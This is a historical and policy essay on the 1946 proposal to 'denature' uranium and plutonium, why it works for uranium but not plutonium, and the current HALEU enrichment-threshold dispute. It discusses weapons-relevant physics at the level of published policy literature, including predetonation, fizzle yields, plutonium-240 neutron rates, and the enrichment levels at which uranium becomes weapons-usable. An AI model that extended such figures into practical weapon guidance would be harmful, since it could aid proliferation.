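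American domestic rules followed a similar course. After a new study in the mid-1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission exempted any quantity of uranium below 20% from its security rules for domestic users, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, set the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium at 20% in 1979. Kemp and colleagues say the reasons are unclear because the details are still classified. They suggest that material between 10 and 20% was rare then, and that an influential industry panel expected future reactors to run on plutonium, so this uranium would have seemed a minor worry by comparison. The shift to plutonium did not happen, because uranium turned out to be plentiful and cheaper to use.

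The IAEA also puts the boundary at 20%. It classes uranium below that level as "indirect use" material, meaning nobody can make a nuclear explosive from it without enriching it further or turning it into another fissile material. Brown and Glaser point out that this does not entirely fit the 1954 analysis. But changing the agency's categories would be awkward. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the amounts assigned to each material determine how often inspectors must visit, so stricter figures would mean more inspections for an agency chronically short of money.

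### The dispute over fuel just under the line

The treatment of uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% attracted little attention while only research reactors used it. Many of the power reactors now under development also need this uranium, which the industry calls high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), a term often used for anything from 5 to 20%. The World Nuclear Association's *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU)* states that more than half of the small modular reactor designs in development will need it. Designers favor 19.75%, just below the 20% limit, because more uranium-235 allows smaller cores and longer running times. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) puts the amounts these projects require at hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes.

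In June 2024 Kemp and colleagues, including the veteran weapons physicist Richard Garwin, argued that this fuel was above the true enrichment threshold for weapons use. They estimated from published data that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon and that a single power reactor might hold enough of it. They also cited J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, who had told Congress in 1984 that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10% enrichment. They wanted the US weapons laboratories to conduct a new study and independent experts to review it. On present information, they favoured restricting power reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12% enrichment. Failing that, they wanted large holdings of HALEU protected as strictly as plutonium, which requires preventing theft and not merely detecting it early. They warned that countries with this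 fuel would be "only days away from a bomb" without such measures.

Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the case unconvincing. They argued that the limit should be set by comparing risks and benefits, and that a lower one would do real harm to nuclear technology. The American Nuclear Society (2024) responded more angrily, calling the line about days "inflammatory" and unsupported. It objected that the article called for a study while stating what the study should conclude. It said that building a weapon from HALEU would be highly complex, and impossible with some types of fuel, and that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It wanted any new limit to be set by international agreement rather than by the United States alone.

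The society is right to question the "days" figure. A country could move that fast only if it had already prepared the rest of the weapon and had the fuel in a convenient form, so the figure is a worst case, but the article presents it as something closer to a forecast. The 60-year record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes mostly from reactors that held little fuel. It supports the old combination of dilution and small quantity, whereas Kemp and colleagues are asking what happens when the quantity is no longer small. Their own calculation can't settle the matter either, since it uses a simple formula with rough public inputs. The people who could settle it work with classified data, as the board's experts did in 1946.

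Both sides also cited a National Academies report. Its chapter on the subject, *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023), found that wider use of HALEU could increase the risks of proliferation and theft. It recommended an official assessment, a parallel international effort, and new American security rules, but did not propose a lower enrichment limit. The society was therefore right to say that the report had not endorsed one, though the report hardly suggests that existing arrangements are sufficient.

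In January 2025 the head of the NNSA (2025), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, replied that it was finalising plans to commission another National Academies report and that its own assessments of HALEU were largely classified. IPFM expected the study to go ahead despite the change of administration that month. The NNSA also has an interest in the outcome because, according to its *DNN Sentinel* (2026), its non-proliferation office dilutes surplus highly enriched uranium into HALEU and supplies it to industry.

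As of November 2026 the line is still at 20%, and the Arms Control Association still reports the 12% figure as something "some experts argue". Meanwhile, in January 2026 the US Department of Energy awarded $900 million each to two companies, General Matter and American Centrifuge Operating, to develop domestic HALEU production. General Matter applied in September to build an enrichment plant on the site of an old diffusion plant at Paducah, Kentucky. It intends to ask in 2027 for permission to make HALEU there and has already begun preparing the site for that. A June 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, which the association cites, found that US rules for commercially producing, transporting and using HALEU were still under development.

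Some of the new fuel falls outside the dispute. World Nuclear News' *Urenco USA marks first commercial LEU+ production* (2026) reports the West's first commercial production of LEU+, an intermediate grade that the company's licence allows it to enrich to up to 10%. Hafstad considered that level safe in any quantity. Reactors that need 19.75% cannot simply switch to it, which is why Kemp and colleagues had called the matter urgent. They wanted companies to know the limit before designing reactors around a fuel that might turn out to be bomb material.

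## Why plutonium was thought to be denaturable, and the evidence that it is not

Uranium-238 denatures uranium-235 by diluting it. Plutonium-240, the main denaturant for plutonium, has little diluting effect because fast neutrons can split it too. The people who proposed it in 1945 and 1946 expected it to spoil a bomb by releasing stray neutrons. Plutonium-240 nuclei often split without any outside cause (spontaneous fission), and each split releases neutrons. If one arrives while a weapon is still coming together, it can start the chain reaction too early, so that the weapon blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has split. This problem, called predetonation, forced Los Alamos to abandon one of its bomb designs in 1944.

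### The plutonium gun

In 1943 the laboratory had two ideas for setting off a bomb. A gun-type weapon fires one piece of fissile material into another, while an implosion weapon uses explosives to compress a single piece. According to *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (Jones 2018), the physicists already thought implosion was the better method, but none of them knew how to make it work. They put most of their effort into the gun because it borrowed from ordinary artillery. However, the gun brought the material together slowly, which gave stray neutrons more time to start the chain reaction too early. The physicists expected most of the stray neutrons in plutonium to come from chemical impurities, which chemists could remove.

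They based that expectation on less than a milligram of plutonium, which had come from a particle accelerator at Berkeley and was almost pure plutonium-239. In a reactor, by contrast, plutonium is exposed to neutrons for as long as the fuel stays in place, and some of the plutonium-239 nuclei absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Glenn Seaborg, whose team had discovered plutonium in 1941, warned that this was likely. Nobody could check until there was reactor-made plutonium to measure. The experimental X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge started up in the autumn of 1943 and had produced tens of grams by the following spring.

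Emilio Segrè measured the spontaneous fission rate of this plutonium at Los Alamos. According to the National Park Service, he worked in a cabin in an isolated canyon, away from the main laboratory's radiation. The samples contained a significant amount of plutonium-240, which Jones says fissions spontaneously about 40,000 times as often as plutonium-239. In a sample with 1% plutonium-240, that 1% would therefore produce about 400 times as many spontaneous fissions as the other 99%.

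Chemists could not remove the plutonium-240 because it is the same element as plutonium-239. Removing it would have required separating isotopes that differ by a single neutron. By then the laboratory had a full model of a bomb built around the plutonium gun, nicknamed Thin Man, and had begun testing it with B-29 bombers in March 1944, according to OSTI, the Department of Energy's office for scientific information. The project's leaders stopped work on Thin Man on 17 July 1944.

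Los Alamos reorganised itself in August 1944 to concentrate on implosion. It chose a design in February 1945 and tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July. The US Army Air Forces dropped a second implosion bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Implosion was fast enough to work despite the plutonium-240 in the plutonium then available, but it was still unclear how a weapon would perform with much more plutonium-240.

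### From a failed weapon to a safe fuel

The share of plutonium-240 depends mostly on how long the fuel stays in the reactor. Operators who want bomb material take the fuel out early, but this wastes fuel, so those who want electricity leave it in longer and get a larger share of plutonium-240. An economical power reactor would therefore denature its plutonium in normal operation, without anyone having to mix anything in. The Atomic Development Authority could have done the same on purpose in its own plants.

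A gram of pure plutonium-240 gives off roughly 900 neutrons a second, which makes the difference between kinds of plutonium easy to estimate:

| Plutonium | Share of plutonium-240 | Neutrons per gram per second |
|---|---|---|
| US weapons material, 1945–1949 | 2% | about 18 |
| Current US weapons-grade | 6% | about 55 |
| Typical power-reactor plutonium | roughly a quarter | about 361 |

(The last figure is higher than plutonium-240 alone would give, because long stays in a reactor also build up other isotopes that fission spontaneously.)

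Plutonium from a power reactor emits about twenty times as many stray neutrons as the plutonium in the first American weapons. A small share of plutonium-240 had been enough to rule out a gun-type bomb. It seemed to follow that a large share would rule out implosion as well, and that any country wanting a bomb would first have to separate the isotopes.

Leo Szilard, the physicist who had helped start the American bomb effort, tentatively raised the idea of denaturing in March 1945. In June, project scientists in Chicago put it more boldly in *The Franck Report* (1945), a memorandum to the Secretary of War about the political consequences of the bomb. They passed on a suggestion that nations might agree to dilute pure fissile isotopes with others "to make them useless for military purposes", while keeping them useful for power. Nobody had yet set off an implosion weapon, so the scientists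 had no test result to check this against.

Seaborg signed *The Franck Report*, although he had noted on an earlier draft that nobody could denature plutonium "by dilution with stable isotopes". His note, written nine months before the board's report, may be a narrower objection than it appears. Plutonium has no stable isotopes, so he could have meant only that it lacks an equivalent of uranium-238, without having considered plutonium-240. He also signed the scientists' statement that the State Department released in April 1946, which called denaturing helpful but said it could not by itself remove the danger of atomic war.

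### Why more neutrons do not mean no explosion

The gun design failed because plutonium-240 made an early start to the chain reaction almost certain, and because the gun was so slow that an early start would have made the explosion very weak. Adding plutonium-240 makes an early start more likely in any weapon, but how much an early start weakens the explosion depends on the weapon.

In the worst case, a stray neutron starts the chain reaction as soon as the plutonium can sustain one. A neutron that arrives earlier makes no difference because it cannot start a chain reaction. The reaction still needs a little time to release enough energy to push the material apart, and the weapon continues to assemble during that time. A slow weapon hardly changes in this interval, but a fast one assembles far enough that the explosion is still substantial.

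A plutonium weapon therefore has a minimum yield, which weapons scientists call the fizzle yield. More plutonium-240 makes a weapon more likely to produce only this yield, up to near certainty, but doesn't lower it. In uranium, by contrast, enough uranium-238 prevents an explosive chain reaction altogether. The 1946 board had said that both plutonium and uranium could be denatured.

Whether plutonium could be effectively denatured depended on the minimum yield of an implosion weapon. If that yield were only a few tons of TNT, denatured plutonium would be close to useless for war, and the board would have been right for practical purposes. Two memoranda from July 1945 gave the figure.

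### The memoranda of July 1945

On 23 July, a week after the desert test, Oppenheimer wrote to General Thomas Farrell and Captain William Parsons, two officers preparing the attack on Japan. He expected the plutonium bomb to explode with the force of 12,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. He put the chance of less than the best performance at about 12%, of less than 5,000 tons at about 6%, and of less than 1,000 tons at about 2%. He wrote that the yield "should not be much less than 1,000 tons" unless a component malfunctioned.

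General Groves sent the Army's Chief of Staff a similar assessment on 30 July. He expected the risk of a smaller blast to rise from 12% to 20% as the Hanford reactors increased production, because faster production made more of an undesirable isotope. Even so, he wrote, "the explosion should be on the order of thousands of tons".

This is very close to the argument against denaturing. Groves was considering plutonium with more plutonium-240, and he concluded that the odds would get worse but the explosion would remain enormous. However, both men were discussing plutonium with a small share of plutonium-240, not reactor fuel, and Groves expected only a moderate increase. Someone still had to notice that the minimum yield would be about the same at a share of 25%. That is easy to see for anyone who has worked out the worst case, because it already assumes that a stray neutron arrives at the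 worst moment, however many there are.

A kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, is small only by comparison with other nuclear weapons. The heaviest conventional bomb of the Second World War weighed about ten tons, casing included. The area that blast destroys also shrinks more slowly than the yield does. It follows the yield to the power of two-thirds, so if a one-kiloton bomb has a sixteenth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, the area comes to

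(1/16)^(2/3) ≈ 0.16,

or about a sixth. Jones puts the lethal area higher, at about 30% of Hiroshima's. The likely reason for the difference is that he also counts people killed by the immediate radiation, which is the main cause of death in small nuclear explosions.

In late 1944, Los Alamos expected its first implosion weapons to yield much less than a kiloton, but kept building them. Even the lowest yield from a weapon made with denatured plutonium would have been higher than what the designers then expected from the best material they could get.

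American practice soon moved the same way. According to Jones, the plutonium-240 content of US weapons material was 2% until 1949, when it rose to 3.8%, and it reached 5.5% in 1951. By 1954 the official figure was almost 9%, though operating problems kept actual production at or below 7.5%. The present figure of 6% dates from 1959. These changes show that the tolerable amount depended on engineering, and that it nearly tripled within five years of the board's report. They don't show that reactor plutonium works in a weapon, because all these figures are far below the plutonium-240 content of what a power reactor makes.

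### What the public could find out

Outsiders couldn't check any of this in 1946, because the board hadn't named the denaturants or explained how they worked, and the official history of Los Alamos, which the philosopher David Hawkins wrote that year, stayed secret until December 1961. Jones identifies its release as the first official disclosure of the plutonium-240 problem. Around 1954, advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission discussed whether to publish the spontaneous fission rate. The mathematician John von Neumann asked whether the Russians probably knowing something already was a reason to release it. The chemist Willard Libby answered that they did not declassify as long as there was doubt.

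The 1961 history revealed that plutonium-240 had ruled out the gun design, but it didn't include the size of the explosion to expect from an implosion weapon that went off early. Without that figure, the inference that plutonium could be denatured looked stronger to readers than before.

Jones believes that Los Alamos studied the real effect of high neutron rates during the 1950s and 1960s, but the results are still classified, so this account is partly reconstruction. The first public sign of such work came in 1970, when Carson Mark, then still head of the laboratory's theoretical division, warned that the "old notion" that reactor-grade plutonium could not produce an explosion, or that modest amounts of plutonium-240 would easily spoil plutonium for weapons, had been "dangerously exaggerated". He gave no yields, so readers had to decide whether to trust him, much as readers in 1946 had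 to decide whether to trust the board, though Mark was warning against relying on a technical barrier and the board had proposed relying on one.

The government declassified Groves's memorandum in 1972 and Oppenheimer's in 1974, apparently without anyone seeing what they meant for denaturing. In September 1976 a research group called Pan Heuristics, under the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, came across the memoranda. Wohlstetter argued that since even the earliest and crudest American plutonium weapon had a minimum yield of about a kiloton, a country that used power-reactor plutonium in a similar weapon could expect at least that much. He published the figures in the journal *Foreign Policy* that winter.

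Jones, one of the researchers who found the memoranda, says that the Energy Research and Development Administration, the agency then in charge of US nuclear weapons work, first tried to reclassify the information. When that failed, it decided to release its own account before Wohlstetter released his. This is a participant's account, and a flattering one, but the timing is consistent with it. In mid-November 1976, Mark and Robert Selden, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, gave a series of briefings on the subject. On his last slide, Selden called the concept of denatured plutonium "fallacious". He wrote that all plutonium isotopes could be used directly in nuclear explosives, and that a high content of plutonium-240 was "a complication, but not a preventative".

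Gilinsky (2011), in *Nuclear Power and Weapons*, describes these briefings as international, which suggests that the government wanted foreign nuclear officials to hear the message too. Victor Gilinsky was a commissioner of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission at the time, and he made the same point in a speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. CCNR's *Findings on Plutonium*, a collection by a Canadian campaign group, reproduces part of the speech. Gilinsky said that reactor-grade plutonium could be used in warheads "at all levels of technical sophistication", and that even simple designs would be "reliably in the kiloton range", though with some uncertainty about the yield.

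### The 1962 test

Until July 1977, the public evidence consisted of calculations and statements by people with access to secrets. That month the government added experimental evidence by disclosing that in 1962 it had set off a nuclear device made with reactor-grade plutonium. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released more details about the test on 27 June 1994, as part of a larger set of disclosures. *New details on nuclear weapons program bared*, an article in *Chemical and Engineering News*, reported them at the time.

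The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* describes a 1962 underground test in Nevada that used reactor-grade plutonium in place of weapons-grade to find out whether such plutonium could be used as an explosive. Britain supplied the plutonium under a 1958 defence agreement. The yield was less than 20 kilotons, and the department called the test successful.

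The department withheld the exact yield, the amount of plutonium and its isotopic make-up because each might help a country trying to build a bomb. This policy is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't compare the yield with what weapons-grade plutonium would have given. The department describes the test as "low yield", but it uses that term for anything below 20 kilotons. Outsiders also can't tell how much plutonium-240 was present, beyond what they can infer from the department's definition of weapons-grade plutonium as containing 7% or less. Some defenders of plutonium fuel have questioned whether the material was like that of a modern power reactor.

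The department combined the test result with its records of other tests and its ability to predict how weapons behave to conclude that weapons "can be constructed with reactor-grade plutonium". It relied mainly on prediction and used the test as a check. Even without the test, the 1945 argument about the minimum would still stand.

The department also explained why the United States does not use reactor-grade plutonium in its own weapons. It is much more radioactive, which complicates the design, manufacture and storage of weapons, and it would require expensive facilities to protect workers. (American law also bars military use of plutonium from commercial reactors.) A government with a choice would prefer weapons-grade material, but these disadvantages wouldn't necessarily stop a government whose only plutonium came from its power stations.

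### The National Academy of Sciences in 1994

Also in 1994, a National Academy of Sciences committee examined whether changing the isotopes in surplus plutonium from dismantled warheads would make it safe. The committee, which included Richard Garwin and other scientists with long experience of weapons policy, concluded in its public report, *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium*, that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can make a nuclear weapon, though some are less convenient or efficient than others.

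The committee accepted the premise behind denaturing. With reactor-grade plutonium, the probability that a stray neutron sets off the weapon early is "very large", and this can reduce the yield substantially. But even if it happens at the worst possible moment, a fairly simple device like the Nagasaki bomb would still yield one or a few kilotons, however high the concentration of troublesome isotopes. More advanced designs could assure a higher yield. The committee estimated that the radius of destruction at one kiloton would be roughly a third of Hiroshima's. The usual rule for blast gives a slightly larger fraction, two-fifths, so the committee's estimate does not exaggerate the destruction.

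Reactor-grade plutonium also gives off more heat and more penetrating radiation than weapons-grade. The committee treated these as further difficulties for a bomb-maker and judged that neither would prevent a weapon. (Some engineers had meanwhile proposed a new form of denaturing based on the heat of another isotope, plutonium-238.)

The committee's report was better evidence than Mark's 1970 warning because it included the reasoning. It cited a classified Livermore study for some of its findings, but it also cited open work by Mark, who had used the 1945 memoranda to calculate how an early weapon would perform at different neutron rates. A physicist without a security clearance could now follow the whole central argument, 48 years after the board published its report.

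Under the board's plan, a government that diverted plutonium could therefore skip isotope separation if it accepted a less predictable yield. Skipping that step would probably eliminate most of the two or three years of warning.

### How much the insiders knew in 1946

When Gilinsky rejected the old notion, he said: "Whatever we might once have thought, we now know". This is how people usually describe a scientific claim that later research overturned. The dates fit that description only in part:

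| Evidence | When it arose | When outsiders could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-240 rules out the gun | 1944 | December 1961 |
| Oppenheimer's minimum of about a kiloton | July 1945 | Declassified 1974, published 1976 |
| Groves on rising plutonium-240 | July 1945 | Declassified 1972, published 1976 |
| Los Alamos studies of high neutron rates | 1950s and 1960s | Mark's hint in 1970; results still secret |
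| Nevada test | 1962 | July 1977, with more in June 1994 |
| Selden and Mark's briefings | November 1976 | November 1976 |
| National Academy of Sciences study | 1994 | 1994 |

One of the board's two claims about denatured material was that no method then known could make an "effective" explosive from it. For plutonium, this was wrong according to information the government already held, unless "effective" excluded an explosion of 1,000 tons. The board may have used the word that way. An explosion of 1,000 tons could look like a failure next to one of 20,000, and a general would not choose a weapon that will probably deliver a small fraction of its intended yield. But the board needed the claim for security, and for that purpose 1,000 tons was effective, because a government doesn't need the best yield to threaten a city.

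Later work did overturn the board's other claim, that more ingenious methods of using the material were "dubious". The Los Alamos studies, the 1962 test and decades of weapons development made American experts confident that better designs could get more than the minimum from reactor-grade plutonium. Nobody could have been as confident of that in 1946, and the board was right to say that developments might alter the situation.

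It is harder to say who should have seen the problem. Oppenheimer had written one of the memoranda and was the board's only physicist. Groves had written the other and sat on the committee that reviewed the board's draft. Lilienthal, Barnard and Winne had little choice but to rely on people like them on this point. Oppenheimer may have seen the connection and thought the word "effective" covered it, which would fit his doubts in *Atomic Explosives* about how far the barrier would deter experienced nations. Or he may never have compared the July figures with the proposal for reactor fuel. He had written them for two officers who wanted to know what a particular bomb would do, and the board was working on a different question under great time pressure. We can't tell from the memoranda which explanation is true.

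Correcting the claim in 1946 required no new experiment. Someone with access to the files had only to ask how large the explosion would be if a bomb made with denatured plutonium went off as early as possible, and the files already contained the answer, about a kiloton. The board could then have kept its claim that uranium can be denatured and dropped the same claim about plutonium, though it would also have had to deal with the plutonium that reactors produce from uranium fuel.

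## What scientists, officials and the public made of denaturing in 1946

The State Department published the board's claim that uranium and plutonium could be denatured on 28 March 1946. Twelve days later it had to issue a statement by twelve scientists because people had misunderstood what denaturing was and how much safety it offered.

### How the press and Congress took the claim

Time quoted the board's sentence that denatured materials "do not readily lend themselves to the making of atomic explosives", calling it cryptic and the "heart & soul" of the report. The magazine said the plan's effectiveness depended on denaturing and that the "harmless" materials would be distributed freely under the plan.

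This was a fair description of the plan for national power stations, which the board could not have called safe without denatured fuel, but not of the rest of the plan. The Atomic Development Authority's monopoly of mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors didn't depend on denaturing. "Freely" was also wrong, because the Authority would have kept ownership of the fuel and supervised its use. And "harmless", even in Time's quotation marks, is a much stronger claim than "do not readily lend themselves". Someone who read only the magazine could easily have concluded that American scientists had found a way to make atomic fuel safe.

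Oppenheimer explained denaturing to members of Congress in person at a committee briefing. In his *Notes for Chapter Nine* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, the historian Gregg Herken records that the explanation baffled them, and that they regretted there was no simpler way to safeguard the peace. Their confusion is understandable, because a full explanation had to cover two unrelated effects under one name. Uranium-238 dilutes a bomb's material, while plutonium-240 sets it off too early. If Oppenheimer left out the secret parts, he could offer them little more than his own assurance.

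### What outsiders could check

Byrnes had published the report for public discussion, but Barnard and colleagues expected that the government would not disclose the facts needed to judge the plan's workability until the United Nations took it up. Until then, as Time put it, "only a handful of insiders knew" how denaturing worked, though scientists around the world could guess.

The claim about uranium was right, and physicists without access to secret information could probably confirm it roughly. The government had published an official account of the basic science in August 1945, and a physicist who knew that uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction could see why adding it would spoil a bomb. The claim about plutonium was wrong, but outsiders couldn't detect the error. To check that claim, they needed to know how often plutonium-240 fissions spontaneously and how large an explosion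 results when a weapon goes off early, and both facts were secret.

Releasing more information would have been politically difficult. According to Wu, Senator Arthur Vandenberg and other members of Congress repeatedly got President Truman to assure them that the United States would release no atomic information until adequate safeguards were in place. Early in 1946, news that spies in Canada had passed atomic information to the Soviet Union hardened this attitude. Pollsters also found that fewer people approved of international control when the question mentioned "bomb secrets". But nobody outside the project could judge whether denaturing was an adequate safeguard without the information Congress wanted withheld.

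Secrecy also made it harder for scientists to correct the claim. Most of those who understood plutonium had learned about it on the Manhattan Project, and they could discuss it publicly only in terms that the project's security officers would accept.

### The statement of 9 April

General Groves convened the twelve scientists after consulting the State Department. All of them still worked for or advised the Manhattan Project. Hans Bethe had headed the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos, and Robert Bacher the physics division. Walter Zinn ran the project's experimental work on reactors, and Seaborg had supervised its plutonium chemistry. Lieutenant Colonel John Ruhoff, another signer, ran the group that handled declassification. Oppenheimer and Thomas, who had signed the board's report in March, signed as well. The group wrote several papers, and the State Department published one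 that it could release "without jeopardizing security".

The scientists began by blaming secrecy for the confusion. They then wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that a control system "based solely on denaturing" would not be adequate, and that the board had never said it would be. This accurately described the March report, which had offered denaturing only as a way to leave more activities under national control. It also answered *Time*'s description of the plan.

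They made one new point, which was that the denaturant affects different atomic explosives differently. In some cases weapons would still be possible, but the denaturant would "reduce their effectiveness by a large factor". The board's wording in March ruled out only "effective" explosives, so it had allowed for such weapons without mentioning them.

The scientists didn't name the cases. They probably meant plutonium, since uranium diluted with enough uranium-238 can't sustain an explosive chain reaction. The wording also fits Oppenheimer's July 1945 memorandum, in which the plutonium bomb's minimum yield was about a twentieth of the highest he expected. But a reader in 1946 couldn't tell whether the exception covered plutonium or uranium, or whether a "large factor" meant twenty or two thousand. A weapon can still destroy much of a city at a twentieth of its full yield, but at a two-thousandth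 it is hardly more powerful than a large conventional bomb.

The scientists estimated that a government would need one to three years to undo denaturing if it first had to build separation plants, or some months if it had them ready. They warned that without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed, it would be "unwise to rely on denaturing" for a delay of even a year.

The two documents differ on several points:

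| Question | The board in March | The scientists in April |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone make a weapon without removing the denaturant? | Not an effective one, by any known method | In some cases, but a much weaker one |
| How long would removing it and making weapons take? | Two or three years for the fuel of one power reactor | One to three years, or some months with plants ready |
| Does denaturing affect all the materials alike? | The same claim for uranium-235 and plutonium | No, the effects differ |
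| Does it harm peaceful uses? | No essential loss | The effects differ, and engineers need more experience |

The warning shows that denaturing depended on inspection, which the board had tried to rely on as little as possible. The board wanted the fuel itself to protect against misuse, so that national power stations would need little supervision. But denatured fuel would delay a government for a year or more only if that government had no separation plant, and other countries could be sure of this only if the Authority was good at finding hidden plants.

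The Authority's own plants also posed a difficulty. The board meant to distribute them among nations to keep a strategic balance, and some would have been enrichment plants. A government with one on its soil could have seized it along with the denatured fuel in its power stations. The seizure would have been obvious, but by the scientists' estimate the warning would have been some months instead of years. Neither document mentions this case, although the board's separate estimate of a year or more for the seizure of Authority facilities may have been meant to cover it.

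The statement has a more serious gap. Its estimate of one to three years assumes that a government removes the denaturant first, but in the next paragraph the scientists admitted that in some cases a government could make a weaker weapon without doing so. Such a government would not need a separation plant, so the estimate would not apply to it. The scientists gave no figure for this shorter route. A reader who compared the two paragraphs could have noticed the omission but had no way to work out the figure.

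They also said they could not estimate denaturing's value precisely without more technical information and much more experience with the peacetime uses and economics of atomic energy. Still, they thought it "most probable" that denaturing would help within the board's plan. They closed by repeating that it could not by itself eliminate the dangers of atomic warfare.

Even a year of warning helps only if somebody acts on it. On 5 April, four days before the statement, Oppenheimer discussed the plan at the New York financier Bernard Baruch's home. John Hancock, a member of Baruch's delegation to the United Nations, wrote in his *Memorandum of Conversation* that Oppenheimer seemed to put great faith in the American people acting quickly if a foreign nation broke the rules. Hancock doubted they would, noting that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, yet the other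 countries had not prepared. He thought launching an atomic attack over a breach would strain America's "moral fibre", and called this "the crux of the issue before us". His objection applies to the whole plan, but especially to denaturing, whose main benefit was time to respond.

### Baruch and the United Nations

Truman had chosen Baruch in March to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. According to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Baruch told Vannevar Bush that he had decided to drop the scientists because "I knew all I wanted to know". But he was more cautious about denaturing than the board. Wu reports that before the negotiations opened, Baruch said it had inspired false hopes. In his opening speech on 14 June, he told the Commission that denaturing seemed to have been "overestimated by the public as a safety measure".

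Baruch was right that the public had overestimated denaturing, but he was a little unfair to the public, which had only the board's words to go on. The board had itself overestimated denaturing in the case of plutonium. Baruch probably took his caution from the April statement, which had been public for nine weeks and made much the same point. He may also have been cautious because his plan depended less on fuel that was inherently safe. He wanted national activities to be licensed and inspected, and he declined to endorse or oppose the creation of national atomic authorities.

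In its first two reports, finished in December 1946 and September 1947, the Commission left open the possibility of national activities using denatured materials, but only if denaturing proved technically feasible. It more readily accepted the other point that the April scientists had defended, that nobody could release atomic energy without uranium. The findings of its *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) gave uranium and thorium "a unique role" in the field.

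Making denaturing conditional was sensible because the delegates couldn't test the claim and got most of their technical information from the United States. They also had no need to decide quickly, since the board had seen no prospect of licensing national power reactors for several years. If the treaty had come into force on these terms, somebody would have had to rule on the feasibility of denaturing before the first licence was issued. That ruling would have required the secret facts about plutonium, so the question might have become pressing much earlier than it did.

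Denaturing received little attention once negotiations began at the UN. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) has no heading for it, but has long ones for inspections, ownership and the safeguards in general. An index is a rough measure of what delegates argued about, and its compilers may have filed the subject under nuclear fuels or reactors. But Wu also found that denaturing never became a major issue, which she attributes to scepticism about the technique and to Soviet opposition to the larger parts of the plan.

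### Why the plan failed

Baruch had changed the board's proposal before presenting it. He wanted violators to face swift and certain punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He also left more of the mining industry privately owned and wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and thorium resources as a first step. The United States would give up its bombs only at a later stage.

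On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would set the penalties for violations in its own law, and the Security Council veto would remain. This plan required the United States to disarm before anyone had a working system to check the others, whereas the American plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its resources while the United States still had the bomb.

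The two governments also disagreed about how far an international body could intervene in a country. Gromyko said that the inspection Baruch proposed could not be reconciled with the sovereignty of states. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", saying it would let the control body interfere in countries' internal affairs. Oppenheimer had already said in April, at Baruch's home, that the plan was entirely incompatible with the Russian system as it then stood. He went ahead because he thought an honourable proposal would show whether the Soviet government was willing to cooperate.

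In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode's lessons for governing technologies such as AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) judge that several causes were each enough to produce the failure. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the two powers had conflicting interests around the world. They argue that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government also wanted propaganda, along with information about the American programme. They also think the veto, which the delegates fought over hardest, was probably worthless in practice, because the only real punishment for a great power that broke the treaty would have been war.

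By late December the Soviet representative had stopped taking part in discussions of the UN Atomic Energy Commission's draft report. The chairman of the working committee explained in a letter printed with the report that the committee had settled the general findings and recommendations except for some passages, all about the veto. The Commission then approved the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. When Truman accepted Baruch's resignation, he called the vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". But a plan to control atomic energy everywhere was of little use unless the Soviet Union took part, and the Soviet Union could also veto it in the Security Council.

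Oppenheimer had predicted a very similar outcome. He expected a report to pass by ten to two, the Soviet Union to veto it, and the American public to take the veto as proof of warlike Soviet intentions. Lilienthal attributed Oppenheimer's pessimism to "nerves". The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

Denaturing probably could not have changed the outcome. If it had worked perfectly for both materials, the Soviet government would still have objected to foreign ownership and inspection, and the American government would still have kept its bombs until the later stages. If the board had admitted in March that plutonium could not be denatured, the Authority would have had to run more of the industry, making the plan even less attractive to Moscow, which rejected the milder version.

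Estimates of how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb probably mattered more than denaturing. In 1945, Bush and Conant had estimated that it would need three or four years, while Groves thought twenty was much more likely. The first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. Byrnes told Baruch's team that the Russians didn't know much about atomic energy. Wu suggests that estimates like these influenced the negotiations, which is plausible, because a government that expects to keep a monopoly for twenty years has less reason to bargain it away.

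### What the authors believed

Historians and teachers have drawn opposite conclusions about whether the board believed denaturing would work. Zaidi and Dafoe write in a footnote that the plan's authors used "denatured" to mean a material that nobody could use for dangerous purposes. This is not technically possible, they add, "but it was believed to be at the time". On this reading, the board made an honest mistake that later science corrected.

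Nuclear Policy 101 gives nearly the opposite account. According to its lecture notes, several of the scientists who advised on the report already knew in 1946 that denaturing could not guarantee safety. They worried that the report had overemphasized denaturing, and demanded the April press release to correct this. On this reading, the public missed caveats that the experts understood.

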